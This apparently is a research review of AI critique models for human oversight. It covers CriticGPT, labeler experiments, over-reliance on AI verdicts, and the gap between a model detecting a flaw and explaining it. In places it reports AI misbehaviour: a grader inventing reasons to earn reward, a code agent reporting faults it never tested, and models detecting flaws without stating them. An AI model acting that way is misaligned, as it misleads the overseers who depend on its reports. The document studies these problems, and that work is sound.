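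One task is to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the supposedly correct program returns 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. A critic would be right to reject this program, but the benchmark would count the rejection as a false alarm. Farrag found 79 programs with real defects that had passed a first check of the labels. One set of tests in the original study had never run, because the code defined the tests without calling them.

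The measured rate of false alarms therefore depends heavily on the answer key:

| Models and answer key | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original key | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original key | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, after a check with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, after a review of disputed programs | 3.7% | 5.9% |

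The last two rows also include Java programs. Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected, so the lowest figures may be slightly too low. Still, most of the false alarms in the original scoring do not look like a stable property of critics. The models missed only about 1% of the buggy programs under either prompt when scored with the most thoroughly corrected key, so asking for an explanation did not noticeably improve their detection.

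It added explanations that a person could check. When it correctly rejected a buggy program, other models judged that its explanation identified the inserted bug 99.5% of the time. Even at these low rates, false alarms make up a large share of warnings when bugs are rare. Farrag calculates that 35% of rejections will concern correct code if 10 of 100 programs are buggy, and 12% if 30 are.

Letting a critic run code does not necessarily reduce false alarms. Farrag also tested OpenAI's Codex agent, running on GPT-6.2 Astra. It accepted none of 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of 143 programs that had passed the stronger tests. It ran commands in 171 of its reviews, and in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. It ran the original program only once, so it almost never tested whether that program had the fault it reported.

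### Larger programs and disputed comments

Bugs are much harder to find in changes to real software. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 174 past changes to open-source projects, each of which had introduced a known bug. The models either reviewed each change once or reviewed it and then looked again for bugs they had missed. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged which comments were useful.

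| Model | Known bugs found, one look | Known bugs found, after looking again | Useful comments, one look | Useful comments, after looking again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 32.8% | 83.6% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.4% | 27.6% | 74.3% | 47.7% |

This is the trade-off McAleese and colleagues described. When pushed to find more bugs, both models did, but their reviews also contained many useless comments, more than half in GPT-5-mini's case.

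The same team repeated the comparison in *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) and did not replicate the result. With three judges and four models, looking again improved both measures for every model. The additional judges do not explain the reversal, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged in both studies and rated 66% of GPT-5.2's second-look comments useful in the first and 89.5% in the second.

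The judges disagreed widely. After GPT-5-mini's second look, GPT-5.4 rated 97.5% of GPT-5-mini's comments useful, while DeepSeek V4 Flash rated 41.7% of the same comments useful. Labels from three experienced developers could not show which judge was right, because any two developers agreed on only 48–75% of 60 sampled comments. Estimates of the share of known bugs the model found varied less, from 28% to 37%, and even the best systems found only about a third.

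Researchers can count missed bugs fairly reliably when they know where the bugs are, but a comment about something else may be a false alarm or a real problem that nobody had noticed. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which tests reviewers on papers with inserted errors, reports only recall for this reason. *SWR-Bench* (2025) does count false positives in reviews of software changes. Some systems produced more than seven false positives per change, and four review methods had a precision below 10%.

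Inserted bugs can also make critics look better than they are. On 42 hardware designs, Mahmud compared real mistakes by code-writing models with small changes inserted by a program. The 12 critics together missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 inserted ones.

### Right verdicts with false reasons

A critic that rejects almost everything will catch most bugs, but its comments may not describe them. Mahmud checked the explanations for all 1,309 correct rejections in the hardware test and found that about 94% identified the real defect. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected one design because of a legal construct and didn't mention that the design's reset was wrong. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. A labeler who checked a false explanation might conclude that the design was fine.

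Training can encourage models to invent flaws. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that grades mathematical proofs and earns a reward when its grade matches an expert's. If a proof is flawed, the model can earn the full reward by giving the right low grade and inventing the reason. The developers therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported problems exist and justify the grade, and used its judgments in the first model's reward.

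A second check also makes it safer for a critic to report more possible errors. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) instructs a proof critic to "err toward flagging" when an essential step clearly lacks a justification, because a separate validator will check the objection. It also instructs the critic to ignore style and any gap that a competent reader could fill by standard methods.

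## What critiques do for the people who read them

A critic is useful for oversight only if people judge answers better with its comments than without them. OpenAI tested this on summaries in 2022 and on code in 2024. In both projects, people given critiques reported more real flaws. But in RLHF, labelers usually choose the better of two answers, and when OpenAI tested that task, model-written critiques made no clear difference.

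### Finding flaws in summaries

In their main experiment, Saunders and colleagues asked labelers to list every flaw they could find in a summary of one aspect of a text. The texts were about 1,500 to 2,900 words long, and labelers had no time limit. Each question had three summaries: one by the model that wrote the critiques, an honest one by a labeler, and one by the same labeler with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. One person reviewed each summary without help and another reviewed it with up to eight critiques, which makes six conditions.

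The system removed duplicate critiques and sorted the rest by the model's estimate of their helpfulness. Labelers could click a critique to copy it into their own list, then reword it there. They reworded only 15.3% of the critiques they used.

Two examples that Saunders and colleagues picked at random show how much the model's critiques varied. One summary of an article about the coronavirus in Los Angeles included the claim that the city was using a Navy hospital ship to move people away from hotspots. The model objected that the article does not claim this, which a labeler could check by searching the article for the ship's name. For another summary, the model wrote five different critiques, all about the misspelled word "principals". Two of them suggested correcting it by adding a letter.

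Overall, labelers with critiques reported about 50% more flaws:

| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which the labeler reported a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of those summaries, from 1 to 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid flaws reported per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

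A longer list of flaws could mean only that labelers accepted whatever the model suggested. The planted flaws are a better test, because the person who planted each one could tell whether labelers had found it. That person also judged whether the other reported flaws were valid. The share that were valid barely changed, so labelers were not just copying bad critiques into their lists.

Labelers with critiques reported more flaws, and a similar share were invalid, so they also made more mistakes. This works out to about 0.39 invalid flaws per summary with critiques and 0.23 without. Even with critiques, labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws. Most of the additional flaws they reported were minor, and most were omissions rather than factual errors, although they also found more of the serious flaws.

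The critic had learned from critiques written by the same group of labelers, so in effect its critiques reminded each labeler of things their colleagues tended to notice. Such reminders can help an inattentive reader check more carefully.

### Four critiques or eight

In an earlier test, Saunders and colleagues compared four critiques with eight:

| Critiques shown | Minutes per summary | Flaws reported per summary |
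|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 |
| Four | 5.82 | 1.06 |
| Eight | 6.26 | 1.31 |

Labelers found 0.32 more flaws per summary with four critiques than with none, and another 0.25 with eight. They may have been about half a minute faster with four critiques than with none, but the difference is small enough to be chance. With eight, they took as long as they did without help.

Critiques did not save time in the main experiment either. Labelers spent about a minute longer on the task for each additional flaw they found. The summaries were also quite easy to judge, taking at most about ten minutes each, so there was little time to save. Saunders and colleagues expected help to be most valuable on harder tasks but warned that their results might not carry over to those tasks.

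Showing labelers the passages that supported each critique saved them a little under a minute but did not help them find more flaws. Highlighting the words that appeared in both the critique and the text saved almost as much time, so at least some of the work of checking a critique was finding the right place in the text.

### Reviewing code with CriticGPT

Reviewing code is harder. The labelers in the CriticGPT study reported a median of five years' Python experience and could run the code and consult reference manuals, but they still needed about fifty minutes per review. When they had help, the form already contained CriticGPT's critique, and they could keep, delete or reword its comments and add their own. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but seldom added any.

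Other labelers from the same group then compared critiques of the same code, again without knowing who had written them. McAleese and colleagues report these overall preferences for detected bugs, the natural errors in ChatGPT's code:

| Comparison | Share won by the first | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT alone against a person alone | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| A person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
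| CriticGPT alone against ChatGPT alone | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

A tie counts as half a win. The intervals cover only 69%, and the more common 95% intervals would be about twice as wide, so the gap of 2.4 percentage points between CriticGPT alone and people with CriticGPT could easily be chance. On inserted bugs, the kind CriticGPT had mostly trained on, labelers preferred its critiques to those of unaided people more than 80% of the time.

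By this overall measure, people did not noticeably improve on the critique they started with. In the separate ratings, people with CriticGPT wrote much more comprehensive critiques than people without it, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They contributed mainly by filtering its comments, which left fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT made alone.

Having people filter CriticGPT's comments is useful because a developer could not get the same result by changing its settings. Suppose a critique contains three true comments and two false ones. A more cautious setting might drop one true comment and one false one, while a person who tests all five can delete just the two false ones. People with CriticGPT achieved a better balance between finding real problems and reporting spurious ones than CriticGPT alone did at any setting.

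However, people with CriticGPT made more false or trivial complaints than people without it. They approved some comments they probably would not have written themselves. They also read CriticGPT's critique before forming their own view of the code, and the study did not test whether they would have done better by reviewing the code first.

The judges in this experiment rated critiques, but RLHF depends on accurate ratings of answers. McAleese and colleagues mostly assumed that people who catch more problems give better ratings. Critiques did lead labelers to lower their ratings of some training answers that others had called flawless, but the lower ratings were not necessarily more accurate.

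### Choosing between two answers

Both OpenAI teams also had people choose between two answers. Saunders and colleagues began with this task. Since there was no answer key for summaries, they used the combined judgment of five unaided labelers as the standard and tested whether critiques brought a single labeler closer to it. Critiques written by people did so by a statistically significant amount, while those written by the model brought a small improvement that could have been chance. Labelers compared the answers faster with help, but the effects took so much labeling to measure that the team dropped the task.

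Since people's critiques helped, the weak results for the model's critiques were probably due more to the quality of those critiques than to the task. The answer key may also have hidden some of the benefit. If a critique revealed a flaw that the five unaided labelers had missed, a labeler who changed their choice because of it could have been marked wrong.

McAleese and colleagues had a better answer key because they used problems like those in programming competitions, where a set of tests determines whether a solution works. They chose hard problems and collected one solution to each that passed the tests and one that failed. Labelers saw both solutions with one critique of each and had 20 minutes to decide which was correct, but could not run the code.

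People did much worse on the hardest problems than on the easiest. The critiques made a small difference that was not statistically significant, and McAleese and colleagues call the results "broadly negative". They suspect that much more computing power went into the solutions than into the critiques. ChatGPT rarely solved problems hard enough to challenge the labelers, so the researchers had to generate many solutions to get suitable pairs, while the critic had only one attempt at each critique.

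Suppose ChatGPT solves a problem once in every hundred attempts. The researchers can generate a few hundred programs and use the tests to find a correct one. The critic has no tests, so to tell the correct program from a convincing wrong one, it may have to work through the problem as well in one try as ChatGPT does in its best of a hundred. Generating many critiques and picking the best might have helped, but McAleese and colleagues did little to test this.

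Other features of the experiment worked against the critic. The critic was an early version without the search procedure that made CriticGPT's critiques more comprehensive. Labelers had less than half the time they usually spent on a review. They also couldn't run the code, so they couldn't check critiques by trying the input that supposedly causes the failure, which is the quickest check for many of them.

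Choosing between two answers also makes false alarms more costly. Suppose a labeler can't check the critiques and picks the solution with no reported serious bug, or flips a coin if the critic reports one in both or in neither. If the critic reports a serious bug in wrong solutions with probability r and in correct ones with probability f, independently of each other, the labeler picks the correct solution with probability

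0.5 + (r − f) / 2

A critic that flags 90% of wrong solutions and 70% of correct ones brings the labeler to only 60% accuracy, even though it misses few bugs. When labelers only had to list flaws in one answer, such a critic could still look very useful.

The imbalance McAleese and colleagues describe could also occur in training, since RLHF samples many answers. A critic may therefore need more computing power than it had in this experiment, at least for answers that are hard to judge.

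### Asking a model questions

A person can also question a model instead of reading critiques. Bowman and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, let non-experts chat with a model before answering multiple-choice questions. They chose tasks on which the model did better than the participants but worse than experts, a design called sandwiching. Researchers can then compare the participants' answers with the correct ones to see whether the model misled them.

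One task used exam questions from a test called MMLU, many of which require specialist knowledge. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of around 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to answer:

| Who answered | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, with the best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
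| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In this experiment, unlike in the CriticGPT study, people and a model together did clearly better than either did alone. Participants learned to ask for particular facts before asking about the question itself. On the exam questions, they often asked about each answer choice separately and restarted the conversation in between, which could reveal contradictions. For the stories, they asked the model for quotations they could look up.

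The results cover only four participants per task, each of whom answered 100 questions with the model. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group who had outscored the model when working alone, getting 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories. Excluding them kept the sandwiching design intact but made it harder to see cases where help was useless. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which could help them work out when to trust the model, while a labeler who judges new work gets no such feedback.

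The model also made people more confident. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. When the combined vote gave an answer the highest possible confidence, 99%, that answer was right only 81% of the time. Some participants had accepted plausible but false claims because they knew too little about the subject to question them.

### Why the results of chatting did not hold up

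In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data on the exam questions and found that participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment. The researchers suspect that many participants gave their own answer if they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

A person could do much better by answering the questions they know and copying the model's answers on the rest. Suppose they know the answers to 40% of the questions and guess among four choices on the others, which gives a score of 55%. The model gets 60% right, both overall and on the questions the person doesn't know. Copying its answers on those questions would raise the person's score to 76% without their ever having to judge whether the model is right.

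This is close to the actual result, but it doesn't prove that participants did this, because they may have written more messages when a question was hard, which would produce the same pattern. The strategy explains little about the story questions, where people knew nothing in advance. But if it accounts for much of the gain on the exam questions, that gain will shrink as models learn what people still know better.

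Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 192 people and questions that few of them could answer, about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each person answered four two-choice questions. The model, GPT-3.5, had answered exactly three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and they received the questioning strategies that had seemed to work for Bowman and colleagues' participants.

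Participants scored 55% before the conversation and 71% after it, four points below the model's own 75%. They answered correctly on 38% of the questions the model got wrong, and incorrectly on about 18% of the questions it got right. Since the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, they lost more by departing from its correct answers than they gained by correcting its mistakes.

Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. They scored 73% overall, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. They did better than the others when the model's own answer was wrong. This suggests that labelers might judge a critic's objection better if they also saw a defense of the answer, which a critic normally doesn't give.

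The second experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who answered 48 questions each and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. They all saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and half also received a list of things to check, written by GPT-4.

In one question, participants chose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" that used different words for "cry". GPT-4 rejected one translation because its word meant "scream". In its list of suggestions, GPT-4 advised people to look up both words, check the rest of the sentence and consider whether there was a better translation. For every question that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts judged at least one of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

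Even so, people with the list scored 73% and people without it 74%, while GPT-4's answers were 75% correct. In the first wave of the study, people with the list did slightly but significantly worse. In the second, with revised instructions and a bonus for correct answers, the two groups did not clearly differ. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

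The list suggested what to check but did not point out a flaw, so a good critique might have helped more. But 20 minutes with a search engine is a lot of time to check an answer, and people still did no better than they would have by always accepting what GPT-4 had written. A study that only compares people with and without help would not show this. Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

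### How help leads people astray

A wrong critique can make people's judgment worse if they tend to accept what a model tells them, and a person who always defers to the model adds nothing to the oversight. Google DeepMind's research agenda *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people might always defer to the AI if they are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation.

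The most detailed evidence on this risk also comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether sentences in answers from Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted what it found, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. For a sentence about strawberries and vitamin C, for example, it quoted one page on how much vitamin C an adult needs and another on how much strawberries contain, then concluded that strawberries are a good source.

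The AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, and unaided people judged 75.1% correctly. The AI also estimated its own confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore accepted the AI's verdict where it was confident and left the other sentences to people, which raised accuracy on the full set to 89.3%.

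They next tested what kind of help people should get with these 280 sentences. Ten separate groups, of about 70 people each, saw different parts of the fact-checker's work or nothing at all:

| Help shown | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

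The last figure follows approximately from the others in its row. When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did far better if the verdict was right and far worse if it was wrong. Quotations alone helped less when the AI was right but did no harm when it was wrong. They were the only kind of help that improved average accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

None of these groups saw critiques that only pointed out flaws, so the result does not apply directly to CriticGPT. But a critique also contains a judgment, often with an explanation. A critique may be safer if it includes something the labeler can check independently, such as an input on which a program fails, because a labeler who is told only that some code is "insecure" mostly has to trust the claim.

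Jain and colleagues found it hard to make people less trusting. Participants relied on wrong verdicts despite repeated warnings that the help could be misleading, and offering double pay for getting at least 80% right did not reduce this reliance. Showing one case for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate" did prevent them from relying too much on the AI, but they were no more accurate than without help. They may have ignored the two cases, which were twice as long as any other kind of help.

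Relying on the same help can also make people's errors more alike. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a paper submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, based on the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only one paper and four people, this could be chance, but it fits the concern that a critique might anchor people's judgments. If labelers all work from the same critique, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

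One possible remedy for over-reliance is to have people commit to an answer before they see any help, which worked in earlier research that Jain and colleagues cite. It was not enough in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment. People had to state how likely each answer was before they talked to the model, but the probability they gave to the model's answer still rose from 53% to 81% on average.

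Another option is to help people look for problems without telling them what to conclude. *ExCritique* (2026) describes a visual tool for people who check large numbers of AI-written explanations. The tool shows the explanations with automatic quality scores, and users write the critiques themselves. In a short controlled test, users found more faulty explanations with this tool than with a simpler one. The test did not include AI-written critiques, so it can't show which kind of help works better.

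The benefits of help can also fade with practice. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment later with the same pool of people, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a clear difference on the 280 hard sentences, and showing people everything, including the AI's confidence, made them less accurate than giving them no help.

Practice may also explain part of the gain in the study's best result, which used ratings from people who saw the quotations. Jain and colleagues collected these ratings after their first comparison of the different kinds of help, and many of the raters could have taken part before. Combined with the AI's confident verdicts, the ratings reached 91.3% on the full set, compared with 89.3% for the earlier ratings without help. In the later repetition, the same combination reached 90.3% without any help.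 Still, CriticGPT helped experienced programmers write more comprehensive reviews, which suggests that help can remain useful to skilled people when the task is hard enough.

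## Flaws a model can detect but does not explain

A critique helps a labeler only if the critic puts the flaw into words. A model may rate an answer as probably flawed and still name nothing that a person could confirm. Saunders and colleagues looked for such cases by comparing three abilities of the same model:

| Ability | What the model does | Example with the detective novel |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | writes an answer | summarizes the novel |
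| Discrimination | estimates how likely an answer is to be flawed | gives a 90% chance that the summary has a flaw |
| Critique | names a flaw that a person can confirm | points out that the summary omits the missing key |

A model that discriminates better than it generates can tell some of its good answers from its bad ones. If its critiques are better than its answers, a developer can improve the answers by showing people the critiques. The discriminator-critique gap is how much better the model is at detecting that an answer is flawed than at naming the flaw. When this gap is large, labelers may approve answers that the model would mark as flawed.

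### Putting three abilities on one scale

A summary, a probability and a written comment are hard to compare directly. Saunders and colleagues therefore measured how well each ability selects the better of two answers:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. To measure generation, the researchers take one of the two at random.
3. To measure discrimination, they take the answer that the model considers less likely to be flawed.
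4. To measure critique, the model writes one critique of each answer. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the researchers take the answer with the less serious flaw. An invalid critique counts as no flaw at all.

The more the selected answers improve on random ones, the stronger the ability.

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and its two answers to a question are independent. Both are correct 36% of the time, both are wrong 16% of the time, and exactly one is correct 48% of the time. The choice between answers matters only in these mixed pairs. Suppose the discriminator picks the correct answer in 75% of them. The critic names a real flaw in 30% of wrong answers, and the person rejects every critique of a correct answer. If neither critique is valid, the person picks at random, so a person using critiques picks the correct answer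 in 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65% of mixed pairs.

| Method of selection | Correct choices in mixed pairs | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 60.0% |
| Critiques | 65% | 67.2% |
| Discriminator | 75% | 72.0% |
| Perfect | 100% | 84.0% |

The discriminator-critique gap is 4.8 percentage points. The critic would have to name a real flaw in half of the wrong answers to close this gap.

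The discriminator chooses between two answers to the same question, so it can't do well just by recognizing hard questions. A simpler test, in which it judged single answers, would allow this shortcut, since answers to hard questions are more often wrong.

### Larger models and their own summaries

A better model makes fewer and subtler mistakes, so its output is harder for a critic made from the same model to critique. Saunders and colleagues tested this with five models of different strengths. Fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries had no flaw that labelers could find, compared with more than 30% of the strongest models' summaries. Even when a labeler had found a flaw, critics were less likely to write a helpful critique of a stronger model's summary.

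The stronger models nevertheless wrote helpful critiques of their own summaries more often than the weaker models did. Their ability to criticize had improved faster than their summaries had become harder to criticize. This supports the idea that critics can keep up with the models they check, but Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to expect the pattern to hold in general. It was less clear on their puzzles, and they did not know whether it would hold if models learned both to answer and to critique through reinforcement learning.

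The comparison with discrimination was less encouraging. On summaries, the discriminator selected better answers than the critiques did, and its lead was about the same for small and large models. The critiques improved with scale, but so did the discriminator. On the puzzles, the sign of the gap depended on the task:

| Task | Which selected better answers |
|---|---|
| Summaries | discriminator |
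| Logic puzzle | discriminator |
| Addition | critiques |
| Putting words in alphabetical order | critiques |
| Multiple-choice questions about a passage | critiques |

The gap may have shrunk with model size on most of the puzzles. It grew on the multiple-choice questions, where the critiques were already close to perfect.

### A measure that favors critiques

Critiques have an advantage in this measurement because someone checks them. In the addition task, the critic can guess that the sixth digit should be 4. A correct guess exposes a wrong answer, while the checker rejects an incorrect one without marking the answer down. The discriminator has to score the answer without any such check on its guess. Saunders and colleagues suspect that this explains why critiques did better than the discriminator on three tasks. They also point out that the advantage is real, because a labeler who uses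 a critic can check its guesses too.

This makes the result for summaries more striking, since the discriminator did better there despite the critiques' advantage. In a further test, people saw eight critiques of each answer instead of one. Their selections improved but still seemed to fall short of the discriminator's.

A discriminator can judge a summary correctly without identifying any flaw in it, so a correct verdict does not show that the model detected specific flaws and failed to report them. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a discriminator might recognize one labeler's writing style and have learned that this labeler's answers attract more complaints. The critic would then have nothing useful to report, because a person's style is not a flaw in the summary. The summaries were also judged against ratings from labelers, who missed many flaws, and a discriminator trained on such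 ratings may have learned to predict what labelers complain about.

### Honest and misleading summaries

In another experiment, Saunders and colleagues avoided the problem of unreliable ratings by using the pairs of honest and deliberately flawed summaries from their labeler experiment, where they already knew which summary was worse. The discriminator scored both summaries. For comparison, the model wrote several critiques of each summary and estimated how helpful each one was. The highest estimate was used as a sign of how bad the summary was, without any person checking the critiques.

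The discriminator was better than the critiques at picking out the honest summary. Writing more critiques helped, but the benefit seemed to level off before they matched the discriminator. Saunders and colleagues took this as a bad sign for a simple form of debate, in which an answer passes only if its strongest critique fails. On this task, such a debate might give a worse training signal than ordinary human ratings.

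The way the model scored its critiques probably contributed to this result. The score estimated whether a critique was valid and helpful, but not how serious the flaw was. One critique of the misspelled word "principals" scored 0.73, while the objection to the false claim about the Navy ship scored 0.78. A spelling mistake in an honest summary could therefore count almost as much as an invented fact in a misleading one. A labeler who read both critiques would easily see which flaw was more serious, so the experiment is weaker evidence against showing critiques to people.

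### When the critic finds what the discriminator misses

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues tried to use discriminators to measure how much of a model's knowledge CriticGPT expressed. They trained models to predict whether a labeler had inserted a bug into a piece of code, and added good and bad code from other sources to make the discriminators as accurate as possible. Small models did poorly, and accuracy rose steadily with size.

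The researchers then selected the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong. If a discriminator revealed everything the model had learned, critics should have caught almost none of the bugs in these programs. They still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. The discriminators' scores also did not predict the critics' performance especially well. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a discriminator is not enough to extract what a model has learned, and they left the gap for future work.

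A discriminator and a critic are two ways of drawing on a model's knowledge, and each can miss something the other finds. So if the two perform equally well in the earlier measurements, the critic still may not have named every flaw the model could detect, because both may overlook the same ones. If the discriminator does better, the critic is clearly leaving something out, either a specific flaw or only a useful statistical clue.

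The critics may have succeeded because writing can help a model reason, as Saunders and colleagues had suggested. A critic has to quote a line and describe what goes wrong there, while a discriminator outputs a score directly. But the 54% figure counts only whether a critique included the bug, not whether it also raised false alarms. The paper also gives no number for the opposite case, in which the discriminator detected a bug that the critic missed. McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread over many lines, which may be the hardest to explain.

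### Verdicts and reasons in current models

Newer studies compare how often a model's verdict is right with how often its reason is right too. For *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts marked the errors in model-written proofs of university-level mathematics. Models judged 888 of these proofs and explained their verdicts, and another model compared the explanations with the experts' notes. These are the results for four of the eleven models on the invalid proofs:

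| Model | Rejected the proof | Rejected it and explained the error correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% |

The average gap across all eleven models was 12.3 percentage points. About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections lacked an adequate explanation. Claude Opus 4.8 has the smallest gap in the table, but it accepted most of the invalid proofs. A small gap can mean that a model detects few errors.

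Similar problems appear in security reviews. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond True or False* that 30.3% of correct verdicts by ten models rested on wrong reasoning. In their opening example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but blamed a call to `sprintf`, which writes formatted text into memory. The real fault was in a call to `strncpy`, which copies text, but the model described using `strncpy` as "good practice". A programmer who trusted this critique would probably change the wrong line and leave the vulnerability in place.

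These models may have detected the real flaw and explained it badly, or they may have guessed. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for guessing. They tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 64 pairs of functions. One function in each pair used memory after releasing it, and the other was the repaired version. The models' verdicts were right 46–60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-5.5 called both versions vulnerable in 44% of the pairs.

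Hu and colleagues also had models record their reasoning in a fixed format, so that a program could check most of it against the code. Errors were as common in the reasoning for correct verdicts as in the reasoning for incorrect ones. If the correct verdicts had come from understanding the bug, I would expect fewer errors in the reasoning for them. So I would not take every correct verdict with a bad explanation as evidence of knowledge that the model failed to express.

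Some of the gap comes from how developers train the models. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, rewarding the proof grader for accurate explanations as well as correct grades raised the average quality of its analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as scored by a second model, while its grades stayed equally accurate. Evidently the grader could already give better reasons, or it could learn to give them without becoming better at grading. Kong and colleagues saw verdicts improve too. Their proof checker rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs when trained on verdicts alone and 72.1% when also rewarded for its explanations, though they measured this on only 94 proofs.

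The gap between detecting a flaw and explaining it nearly disappears when the evidence is in one place. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested models that compare an answer with a set of documents. When the models reported an error, they cited the right passage 94.0–98.5% of the time. Such an error is a mismatch between the answer and a document, so a model that notices it has usually also found the explanation.

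Models can also locate an error but fail to tell the flawed text from a correct version. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) gave 15 models pairs of medical notes, one with an error and one without. The models most often failed by calling both notes wrong. In about 70% of these failures on one set of notes, they had pointed to the sentence with the error. A labeler who looked only at the highlighted sentence might learn something useful, but the verdicts would not help them decide which note to trust.

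### Producing an answer and judging one

The original comparison also included the ability to produce an answer, and newer results on this ability vary with the task. *DistressBench* (2026) examines replies to people in a crisis. Many replies omitted things a good reply should contain, such as practical resources. When researchers later gave 22 models the relevant criterion, the models failed to distinguish a reply that met it from one that didn't in only 4.1% of cases. Reply length explains some of their choices, but the models recognized the missing behavior much more reliably than they had produced it.

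In mathematics, models often have the reverse problem and miss errors that they can avoid in their own work. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models are worse at locating the error in a student's solution than at solving the problem. In Kong and colleagues' tests, only 2 of GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs failed because of a structural error, such as an incomplete argument, but it accepted 25 invalid proofs by other models that had errors of this kind. Because a model can avoid a mistake by habit and still not notice it in someone else's work, a critic may not recognize every error that an equally capable model knows how to avoid.

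A model may also detect a problem and not mention it because nobody asked. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) gave models questions that contained a false assumption. OpenAI's o4-mini objected without being asked to in only 4.0% of cases, but models in general found far more of the false assumptions when told to check. A critic is always told to check, so this kind of omission is the easiest to fix.

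### Why a warning needs a reason

Suppose a discriminator gives a program an 80% chance of containing a bug, but the critic cannot locate it. The labeler searches for half an hour, finds nothing and approves the program. The rating then rewards the answering model for buggy code, even though the discriminator had detected the bug. If the labeler instead rejects the program because of the score, the labeler is deferring to the discriminator rather than supervising the answering model.

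A developer could skip the labeler and train directly on the discriminator's score, though a score, unlike a critique, doesn't give people a claim they can test. Training on the score can work where correct labels exist, such as for proofs that experts have marked. But on harder tasks, the discriminator learns from people who miss the flaws the critic was supposed to reveal. Saunders and colleagues warn that such a discriminator might come to prefer misleading answers. They also argue that developers have little insight into how a system trained only on outcomes will behave in new situations.

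A model with no discriminator-critique gap could explain to people why each of its poor answers was poor. Saunders and colleagues thought closing the gap could plausibly be a large step towards solving the technical side of alignment.

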